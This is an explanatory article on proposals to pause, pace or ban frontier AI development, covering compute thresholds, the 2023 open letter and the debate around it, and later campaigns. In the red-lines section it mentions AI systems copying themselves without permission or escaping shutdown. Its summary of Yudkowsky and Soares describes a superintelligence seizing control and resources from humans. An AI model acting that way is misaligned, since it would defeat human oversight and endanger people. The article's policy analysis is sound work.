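# Proposals to pause AI development, and Chollet's proposed moratorium on overreaction to large language models

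## What counts as an AI pause?

An AI pause is a temporary halt to specified work on artificial intelligence, most often the training of the most capable general-purpose models. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Researchers, campaigners and legislators have since proposed longer and stricter halts, and in 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began to call for slower development. In response to the 2023 letter, the AI researcher François Chollet instead proposed a six-month moratorium on overreaction to large language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots), which would restrain people's reactions to the technology but not the research.

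The term "pause" can describe both a company holding back one model for six weeks and a treaty banning a whole class of machines for decades. Each proposal acts on a particular step in building a model, so telling proposals apart requires some knowledge of how developers build one.

### From chips to users

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and making one requires specialised chips that very few firms can supply. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, counts three makers of the high-bandwidth memory these chips need and one maker, ASML, of the most advanced lithography machines, while TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Because there are so few plants, governments could in the worst case halt the production of new chips. In October 2026, a group of more than two dozen researchers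 proposed a milder measure, under which factories would stop making chips that can train new models and make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and one of the group, suggested a halt of perhaps ten years in an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

Once a developer has the chips and has collected and cleaned an enormous body of text, images and other data, it can start pretraining. The model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters whenever the output is wrong. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science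 by an international group of experts. Most pause proposals target this step, which is long and expensive and comes before any dangerous ability exists. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude developer Anthropic, postponed pretraining of the company's next flagship model by at least six weeks, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports.

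Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but little polish, which developers then refine in post-training. They train it further on chosen examples from a field such as medicine, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. A halt could also happen at this stage, most obviously during testing, when a company or a regulator can refuse to let a model go further until it passes. Amodei's outline for US legislation, published on 30 November 2026, would authorize the government to block models that testers find unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

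A pause could also apply to a model's release, which may be internal or public. A company can give a model to its own staff long before the public sees it, and the staff may use it to build the next model. A rule that delayed only public release would not affect that work. Amodei's outline therefore also includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable systems with less and less human work.

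The last step is inference, which means running a trained model, as a chatbot does for every reply. Governments could in principle intervene here by switching models off or restricting what they may do, but people who draft treaties try hard to avoid this because it is far easier to prevent a dangerous model from being trained. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, controls have to cover its use as well as further training, and controls on use are more invasive. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, explains that inspectors would have to detect forbidden tasks among ordinary ones or verify that chips run only approved models.

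### Four words and four questions

A *pause* is a temporary halt to a stated kind of AI work. A company may adopt one on its own, or an authority may impose one. A *moratorium* is a pause set by an authority or an agreement, with a stated length or a condition for lifting it. A *ban* prohibits the work with no planned end. *Pacing* slows development without stopping it, for example through speed limits or waiting periods.

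Public debate does not keep to these meanings. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. Newspapers reported it as a call for a ban, but it is a call for a moratorium, because the prohibition would lapse once there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 is a ban in the strict sense, since it would outlaw superintelligence permanently. "Pacing" is an even looser term. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define it as "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed" in a given jurisdiction, which could include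 a full stop.

So a proposal's label is a poor guide to its content. It is safer to ask what would stop, whom the halt would bind, how long it would last, and what people should do in the meantime.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a laboratory choosing how fast to develop AI. In this model, a pause is extra time spent at a single level of capability, while the existing system continues to pose whatever danger it already poses. If the laboratory learns nothing during that time and its computing power does not grow, the pause only prolongs exposure to that danger, so any benefit has to come from what happens during the pause.

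Three invented cases show the questions at work.

| | A company delays one model | A law caps training compute | A treaty prohibits superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops? | Pretraining of the company's next model | Every training run in the country above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | Work towards AI far beyond human ability |
| Whom does it bind? | The company | All developers in the country | The states that sign and, through their laws, the developers there |
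| How long does it last? | Three months, or longer if the company chooses | Two years, unless the legislature renews it | No end date |
| What happens meanwhile? | Engineers repair security flaws | A regulator hires and trains model testers | Inspectors check compliance; narrow medical and scientific AI continues |

The company's delay is a pause, but it is the weakest of the three because the company can end it at will and its rivals carry on. Anthropic's real delay looks much like it. Dozens of engineers moved from expanding capabilities to safety, security and related work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, while smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January. In the same essay, he wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". This is consistent with the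 delay, which halts only one step at one company rather than AI development as a whole.

The law in the second column has the form of a moratorium, with an authority behind it and an expiry date, but it may not pause AI progress. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a cap on training compute would not, even if governments set it below what developers commonly use today, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models trained within the cap. A law of this kind is a moratorium on large training runs, but it only slows the growth of capability, which is closer to pacing. Supporters ought to know whether they want to stop large training runs or slow capability growth.

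The treaty is a ban because it has no provision for ending. Adding a clause that lifts the prohibition once scientists agree that development is safe would make it a moratorium. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a moratorium of this kind, called a "Halt". It might last years, decades or centuries, and could end when humanity has justified confidence that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe. Narrow systems for biology and medicine would remain legal throughout, and more kinds of work would become legal as understanding improved.

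The treaty's main difficulty is in the top row. Inspectors cannot search a data centre for superintelligence, because nobody has built it and it might be hard to recognise before it was finished. They need something they can measure beforehand, and drafters usually choose training compute.

### Training compute as a measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers stored in a format that allows fractions. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second. In an example from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so a week at full speed comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips a week, or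 5,300 of them ten weeks, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need ten times as many chips for the same time. Real runs need more chips or more time because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

Training compute is a useful measure because of scaling laws. As developers put more compute into pretraining, the model's prediction error falls in a regular way, and lower error tends to go with greater capability. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the total computation in a training run as "a good proxy" for judging whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4".

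Compute also has practical advantages over more exact measures. A developer can estimate it before a training run begins, whereas capabilities can only be tested once a model exists. A cloud provider can check it without learning how the model works. Large amounts of compute are expensive, so a high threshold spares small firms. Compute also depends on physical goods that suppliers can withhold, a property that *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists as "excludability".

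Laws and policy proposals already use training-compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would cover developers who train above the same figure. These measures attach duties such as testing, reporting and audits to the largest models, but none of them stops a training run. Heim and Koessler defend this use of compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, which then determines what the developer must do. They accept precautionary restrictions based on compute alone, provided that regulators can remove them later if they prove unnecessary. A cap relies more heavily on the threshold,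 because the threshold alone determines which models nobody may build.

Compute is an imperfect measure of a model's capability and danger. Algorithms improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, and a fixed cap allows steadily stronger models. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, passes on much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Some specialised models could be dangerous at a scale far below any legal threshold.

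Post-training poses a different problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning typically uses about 1% of the compute used in pretraining. They would count only pretraining, partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly and a regulator could hardly remeasure it each time. The AI Act's recitals instead count the compute used for everything done to enhance a model before deployment. Heim and Koessler's advice has aged since 2024, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use.

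That extra compute at the time of use is the largest gap. "Reasoning" models produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can also have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more compute during inference. These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would fall under every threshold just mentioned, and none of the existing regimes that Ansari surveys imposes any duties related to inference.

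How much this weakens the case for thresholds depends on their purpose. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects fixed thresholds to fail. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges what thresholds are for, since a first filter can be rough if closer scrutiny follows. That reply defends a reporting rule well, but it defends a cap much less well, because a cap has no second stage to correct its mistakes. Supporters of a cap can lower it over time and restrict research that makes training more efficient, as the regime in *The Closing Window* would, but the halt would then cover the work of individual researchers as well as a few enormous data centres.

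### The other "AI moratorium"

In US politics, "AI moratorium" can also mean a freeze on state laws that regulate AI. In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year freeze into President Trump's tax and spending bill. When it met opposition, they changed it so that only states that held off from regulating AI could receive certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. A last attempt to save it cut the term to five years. Governors of both parties objected, and the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. The freeze would have stopped more than 1,000 bills then before state legislatures, according to Tene's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*.

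The freeze is not an AI pause under the four questions. It would have stopped state governments from making AI laws while leaving companies free to train whatever they liked. In that respect it is close to the opposite of a pause, but Congress could do both in one statute by capping training nationally and overriding state laws.

Efforts to override state AI laws continued after the vote. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from placing new duties on developers in three areas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November 2026, one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the bill, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November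 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Technology companies want one national standard and argue that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. At a debate on a proposed three-year override, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI," according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

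## What did the 2023 open letter ask for, and what came of it?

Three months before the open letter, Katja Grace (2022) complained in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* that people who feared an AI catastrophe had hardly considered slowing AI down. They had spent years trying to make advanced systems safe, and assumed that somebody would build such systems regardless. She used "slowing down" to mean slower progress overall, for example from a fall in funding; a shift of people and money from riskier to safer work; or a halt to certain kinds of work until there was strong confidence in their safety.

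The blogger Scott Alexander had already set out reasons not to pursue the idea. He argued that campaigners would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, leaving reckless developers in front. He also thought that worldwide coordination looked close to hopeless, and that safety researchers would lose friends inside the AI companies whose goodwill they needed. Grace thought such arguments overrated the force of economic incentives. She pointed out that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She added that people also coordinate without treaties. For example, hardly anyone wears Victorian dress in the street, even among those who find it more beautiful, because it would look odd. The vaccine case does show a regulator holding back something valuable for decades,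 though fashion is a poor guide to an industry with billions of dollars at stake. Grace had no firm view on whether to slow AI research, but she thought the first guess should be a strong "probably".

### The request

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is under two pages long and dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It became widely known on 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories. Its central request is a single sentence asking "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

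The letter left almost every term of that request partly undefined. The pause was to last at least six months, with no maximum. GPT-4 was the threshold, but OpenAI had disclosed unusually little about the model, so outsiders could not tell exactly where that was. In an FAQ of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute suggested that a limit on training compute could serve as the threshold, but proposed no figure. The letter asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", but it did not name those actors or explain how to verify a pause. It called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, but did not define "quickly".

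The letter was more specific about what should happen during the pause. Companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. Systems built to these protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a very demanding standard. In a footnote, the institute cited as precedent the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but those principles only require that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk". A new car would meet the OECD's standard, but it is much less clear that it would meet the letter's.

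Developers would meanwhile work on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and reliable. They would also help governments set up new regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, label AI-generated content, and establish legal liability for harm caused by AI. The letter also called for public funding for safety research and for institutions to deal with economic and political disruption. Legislatures rarely do even one of these things in six months, and the institute admitted in its FAQ that the programme would "undoubtedly take longer".

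The letter also called for developers to build powerful AI systems only once there is confidence "that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable", with more confidence required for systems with greater possible effects. This condition had no time limit. The institute did not explain what should happen if six months passed and nobody had that confidence. Readers could take the letter as a call for either a short pause or an open-ended halt, and critics attacked it on both readings.

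To justify its timing, the letter quoted OpenAI, which had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast their compute grew. The letter said that point had come. It also cited earlier halts in other sciences, such as human cloning, as precedents.

According to its FAQ, the institute was asking only the few developers able to train models beyond GPT-4 to pause. It did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market. Its "central hope" was that competing companies would use the time to agree on safer ways to proceed. The institute believed that these companies would privately welcome a pause but felt unable to stop alone.

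### Who signed, and why

Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The letter spread on social media before its planned release, and some people maliciously added the names of others who had not signed. The institute then had to remove those names.

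Famous names gave the letter its publicity, but they are little evidence of what the signatories expected. For a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of them and reported the answers in *Why They're Worried*. They emailed the first hundred signatories with publicly available addresses and nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

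Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several doubted that it was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. A large majority did not share its more apocalyptic fears and worried more about false information, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, weapons and lost jobs. They all believed that AI development was moving too fast.

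These signatories mainly wanted to get someone's attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators because he thought a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". Others hoped to reach the public. Joe Kwon, an AI researcher, would have been content if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulation, even if the moratorium failed.

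The sample is tiny, leans towards MIT, and leaves out everyone who declined to sign. Only about a quarter of those approached took part. Still, people who give up half an hour to discuss a letter are probably more committed to it than the average signatory, so selection is unlikely to explain their lack of faith in the pause. Bengio, in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, likewise called the hope of persuading the technology giants "slim", and signed to alert the public. The signatures are good evidence that many experts wanted slower development and public debate, but weak evidence that those experts expected a six-month pause or thought it was the best policy.

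The number of signatories is uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 within two months, but the institute's count was still just over 30,000 that September. Some of the difference may be names the institute had not yet verified.

### Objections and replies

People with such different worries could sign the same letter because the drafters had included all of those worries. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, supported the letter but regretted that it combined them. He argued that propaganda and lost jobs are serious problems, but that they need very different treatment from the danger that machines take control of the future or kill everyone. Combining them also led to the letter's demand for confidence that a system's effects would be positive. If "effects" includes effects on employment, hardly any important technology could meet that standard, and the rule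 comes close to a ban that nobody has openly proposed. Mowshowitz would instead have required developers to be certain that they could contain a new system and that it posed no threat to humanity's existence.

He also offered the best defense of the drafters, which was that a joint appeal made strategic sense because a pause in training was the only readily available step that would prepare the ground for dealing with either kind of danger. Not everyone found the reasoning coherent. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was spending that year at OpenAI working on AI safety, asked in *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason* how people who had mocked GPT as stupid could now call for a halt because it was dangerous. If the trouble was stupidity, he wrote, a smarter GPT-5 ought to be safer.

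Aaronson might have had in mind people like the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had long criticised language models but signed the letter anyway. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus saw no contradiction. He still thought the models were unreliable and far from human-level general intelligence, but argued that an unreliable system can do great damage if companies put it into everything at once and nobody regulates them. This answers the charge of inconsistency but gives less support to the pause, because it is an argument about how companies deploy models, and the letter would have let them keep deploying GPT-4 as widely as they liked.

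In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan matched each of the letter's fears with a harm already under way. They worried less about machine-made propaganda than about people trusting chatbots that produce plausible errors. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found mistakes in 41 of them. Instead of the end of all jobs, they pointed to artists whose work companies had used without payment, and to workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour. They thought rogue superintelligence was a less urgent problem than attackers already being able to trick chatbots into leaking confidential data. A pause on new training would not fix any of these problems. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now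 Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, similarly feared that a focus on hypothetical risks would draw attention from the regulation and enforcement that people needed immediately.

The Future of Life Institute replied that the two concerns are compatible, and that it already backed measures against present harms, including the EU's AI Act. The letter asks for liability and audits, which would help some victims of existing systems. But those requests could be met without a pause, so the reply is a better defense of the letter as a whole than of the six-month pause.

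Kapoor and Narayanan also objected on technical grounds. Language models are far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, the knowledge is widespread, and a compressed version of Meta's LLaMA model already ran on a 2020 laptop. They also thought that progress now came mainly from connecting models to other software, not from making them bigger. Mowshowitz agreed that there was almost no hope of controlling a model like LLaMA once it was public, but he concluded that training is therefore the step to control. Training is slow and expensive and needs specialised equipment, while a small group can do almost everything that comes afterwards. Large training runs are still the easiest step to restrict, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that more and more of the recent gains have come from work after pretraining.

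Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his work on deep learning, objected more to government enforcement of the pause than to the pause itself. He argued that only governments could realistically carry out a moratorium, and that having them halt technologies they do not understand would be "anti-competitive" and "awful innovation policy" (Meyer, 2023, *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*). He also argued that it would delay useful applications in education, healthcare and food. In *Time to push back on AI pessimism*, which followed an online discussion with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, Ng added that the letter's premises about harm were sensationalistic.

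Mowshowitz found it odd to criticise a call for coordination on the ground that nobody would coordinate. He estimated that at most four organisations could train anything beyond GPT-4 within six months, and the letter's first step was for them to agree among themselves. He granted that long-run government enforcement would have serious drawbacks and could lock in the companies already ahead. But he was wrong that nobody had suggested enforcing the first step politically, because the letter's sentence about a moratorium proposes this as a fallback. Ng was therefore attacking something the institute had really proposed. Whether the fallback was bad policy depends on how dangerous the next systems were likely to be, and Ng and Mowshowitz disagreed about that. Other critics feared that a pause would give China an advantage.

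Aaronson asked why the institute had chosen six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. A friend in academic AI told him that researchers had started writing papers on the safety of ChatGPT, only for OpenAI to release GPT-4, and that the friend did not want to throw away his work again when GPT-5 appeared. Aaronson remarked drily that six months was about enough time to get papers into conferences. Mowshowitz thought this too cynical. He argued that six weeks would achieve nothing and nobody would agree to six years, so six months was a sensible guess at a period both useful and acceptable. This is a fair defence, but it implies that the institute chose the length for its political appeal and did not work it out from the tasks on the list. Aaronson did not rule out joining the letter's supporters, and wrote that one major human tragedy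 caused by a generative model might have been enough to persuade him.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, thought the institute had asked for too little. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), an article for Time magazine, called a six-month pause better than nothing, but Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger. His main concern was what would happen after AI passed human intelligence. He wanted to shut down large training runs altogether, and the article said nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if stopping such runs required it. Aaronson considered this position consistent, unlike that of many signatories, because its conclusions follow from its premises, but he doubted the premises. He thought the story that begins with a GPT-5 training run and ends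 with everyone's death had "a few too many gaps".

Mowshowitz, who took the risk of extinction seriously, also expected very little from the six months themselves. The companies could have kept collecting data, refining GPT-4 and building products around it, then trained a better GPT-5 half a year later. He valued the pause as practice, and wrote that a first attempt would come too late unless it came too early. Companies that had paused together once would have some reason to trust one another when a pause mattered more, and he thought a lack of such trust was often the biggest obstacle to coordination.

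This kind of practice only helps if the companies take part. If they ignore the appeal, each may learn that the others will not stop. Mowshowitz reports a related worry from the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, that an early alarm could make people less inclined to listen to a later one. Marcus thought doing nothing was the most foolish course and complained that most critics had proposed no alternative. Kapoor and Narayanan, however, had proposed that governments regulate applications through product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for search engines and for medical tools. Marcus did accept one criticism, that the letter was full of hype, which is the complaint closest to Chollet's moratorium on overreaction.

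### Six and twelve months later

No pause followed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, so its plans may have overlapped with the letter's request for a while. But this was a matter of scheduling. OpenAI made no commitment to its rivals and gave outsiders nothing to verify. On the letter's first anniversary, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies "have not paused" and had, if anything, sped up. He would have had good reason to report a success if there had been one.

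The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, credited it with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" in a press release titled *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (21 September 2023). It noted that since the letter's publication the EU had strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress had held hearings on large-scale risks, and emergency meetings had taken place at the White House. Polls showed widespread public concern, and Britain was preparing a summit on AI safety. Signatories quoted in the release disagreed about the value of these developments. Bengio praised the openness of governments and lawmakers, while Marcus saw "lots of photo opportunities" and no new laws, and noted that no major company had committed to openness about its training data.

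By March 2024 Aguirre could cite three more developments. President Biden had signed an executive order directing developers to share safety test results with the government. At the British summit, 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a promise to cooperate on safe AI. The European Parliament had passed the AI Act. All three resemble measures the letter proposed for a pause, such as oversight, testing and new regulatory powers. None of them stopped a training run, and Aguirre described the most powerful systems as still largely ungoverned.

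It is unclear how much of this the letter caused. The EU was already working on the AI Act, so the letter did not start that process, though it could have affected the final text. The institute's own FAQ, written within days of the letter's release, lists the act among measures the institute had already supported. The hearings and White House meetings followed the letter, but they also followed the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had alarmed both legislators and signatories. A separate organisation also pressed for a halt, asking the US Federal Trade Commission in the same week as the letter to stop new GPT releases.

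UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, used the letter to urge its member states to move faster on its principles for AI ethics, which is a small but more direct link, though the institute is the only source for it. The letter also made the idea of a pause widely known. Marcus's Twitter post promoting it got more than five million views, his most for any post. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who signed the letter, said he had supported it to make experts' fears known and see how people responded, and the letter achieved both aims.

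Neither of the institute's reviews estimates what would have happened without the letter. Reiner thought it had probably slowed the companies a little, but he admitted it was "impossible to know" whether they would otherwise have rushed even more. The letter had appealed to the companies first, and to governments only if the companies failed to pause. A year later, Aguirre had given up on voluntary restraint. He wrote that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside" and appealed to lawmakers.

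## How have the proposals changed since 2023?

The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hardly anyone asks for that now. Campaigners who still want a halt want training of the most powerful systems to stop until somebody knows how to make them safe, or to stop permanently. Others want to ban particular uses of AI or stop companies from building the data centres it runs on. Most recently, in mid-2026, employees and chief executives of AI companies began asking for development to continue more slowly.

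### Campaigns for a halt or a ban

Two months after the letter, Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job as a chief executive on hold and founded PauseAI, a protest movement, in Utrecht. PauseAI wants a temporary, worldwide halt to training the most powerful general AI systems. Under its proposal, an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee AI. Developers could train a general system only if they could guarantee its safety, and release it only if it had no dangerous capabilities.

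The 2023 letter also made further development conditional on confidence in its safety, but readers mostly remembered the six-month pause. PauseAI kept the safety condition without the six-month limit, so it is proposing a moratorium that could last very long, since no developer can guarantee the safety of a frontier model today. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and a year later its supporters demonstrated in thirteen countries before an AI summit in Seoul. Meindertsma considered the 2023 Bletchley Declaration a small first step and wanted binding treaties.

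Stop AI, an activist group formed in Oakland, California, in 2024, wants to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that would match people across most intellectual work. Developers would presumably reach AGI before superintelligence, so this ban would forbid more than a ban on superintelligence alone. The group also uses more disruptive methods than most campaigners, and police have arrested some members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

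Yudkowsky had refused to sign the 2023 letter because it asked for too little. In September 2025 he published his full case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that developers do not choose a model's goals, because training only makes the model behave well on the examples it meets, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. A system far more intelligent than people would pursue whatever goals it had. It would probably take energy, materials and control away from humans, because having more of these makes almost any goal easier to reach. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but they say nobody could learn from this one because it would kill everyone.

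Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty under which governments would gather powerful AI chips in places that inspectors can monitor. Nobody could keep more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international supervision. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of that time, is about three times as fast as the A100 in the earlier example, and eight of them would need about 40 years at full speed for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit is so low because nobody knows how little computing power a dangerous system would need once methods improve. For the same reason, Yudkowsky and Soares would outlaw publishing research that makes training more efficient.

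These measures follow from the premises but also depend heavily on them. People who think a disaster is merely possible might accept a treaty on giant data centres, but they would need much more persuading that the police should investigate a university for having more than eight chips.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, is less detailed. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with scientific consensus and public support. People who agree on little else signed it, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the methods behind current AI, as well as Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump.

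So many different people could sign the 2025 statement partly because it leaves so much open. The institute did not say who would judge whether a consensus existed, how to enforce the prohibition, or when an ordinary training run becomes an attempt at superintelligence. The statement is much stricter than the 2023 letter about what may eventually be built, but less clear about what anyone must stop doing now. The letter would have stopped the next large training run at a handful of companies, while under the statement those companies could keep training and argue that they had not yet come close to superintelligence.

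Legislators took up the idea in September 2026. That month, Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced a private member's bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and Sanders and Casar proposed their permanent ban in the United States. When Amodei published his own legislative outline two months later, Casar replied on social media that blog posts are nice but laws are better, Common Dreams reports.

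### Limits on dangerous uses and on data centres

A government could also prohibit only the things it fears most from AI. In September 2025, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations, the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations backed it, including Hinton, Bengio and some senior staff at AI companies. They asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 prohibiting certain AI behaviours and uses, and to enforce it.

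The organisers gave examples of red lines but left the final list to governments. Some concern human decisions, such as giving an AI system command of nuclear weapons or using AI for mass surveillance. A state can forbid these uses without slowing research. Others concern the system's own behaviour, such as copying itself without permission or escaping human attempts to shut it down. Developers often cannot tell whether a model will do these things until they have trained it. If regulators required evidence before training that it would not, developers who could not supply that evidence would be unable to train the model. Whether the call amounts to a pause therefore depends on which red lines governments choose and whether developers must prove in advance that their models will not cross them.

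The campaign against new data centres began with more local complaints. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups asked the US Congress for a national moratorium on building them, citing electricity bills, water use and emissions. Sanders called for one the same month. He was also worried about jobs and the power of a few very rich men, and wanted to give democracy time to catch up with the technology.

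A halt to data centre construction is practical because data centres are easy to see, and local authorities can refuse permission for one without waiting for a treaty or understanding how a model works. But it is a blunt way to restrain frontier AI. Existing data centres would carry on, and a company short of computing power could move chips from serving customers to training its next model, or build abroad. The halt would also restrict hospitals and small businesses that only want to run existing models. The October 2026 proposal to make chips that are good only for inference would also act on the supply of computing power, but with less effect on these users. None of these drawbacks counts against the moratorium for people whose complaint is the water or the electricity bill.

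### How AI companies came to ask for slower development

In 2025, Anthropic mainly wanted laws requiring developers to disclose how they were addressing risk. It supported such laws in California and New York, and another in Illinois in early 2026. By June 2026, Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough. He wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and called for binding regulation, with technical testing of frontier models similar to the testing the US Federal Aviation Administration requires to certify aircraft.

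In the same month, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a statement about AI systems that help develop their successors, and called for the option to slow down. Such an option has no effect until someone uses it, but preparing it takes work. A government must be able to see a company's training runs before it can slow them, and companies cannot slow together if they have no way to tell whether the others have slowed.

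Employees of AI companies went further in July with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked governments to pace the development of frontier AI. In an outside assessment, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, found empirical support for the claim that AI research is moving rapidly towards full automation. They were less sure how much automation would speed up the growth of capabilities, or how severe the resulting risks would be. They concluded that some preparation was justified anyway, and followed up with 23 policy recommendations.

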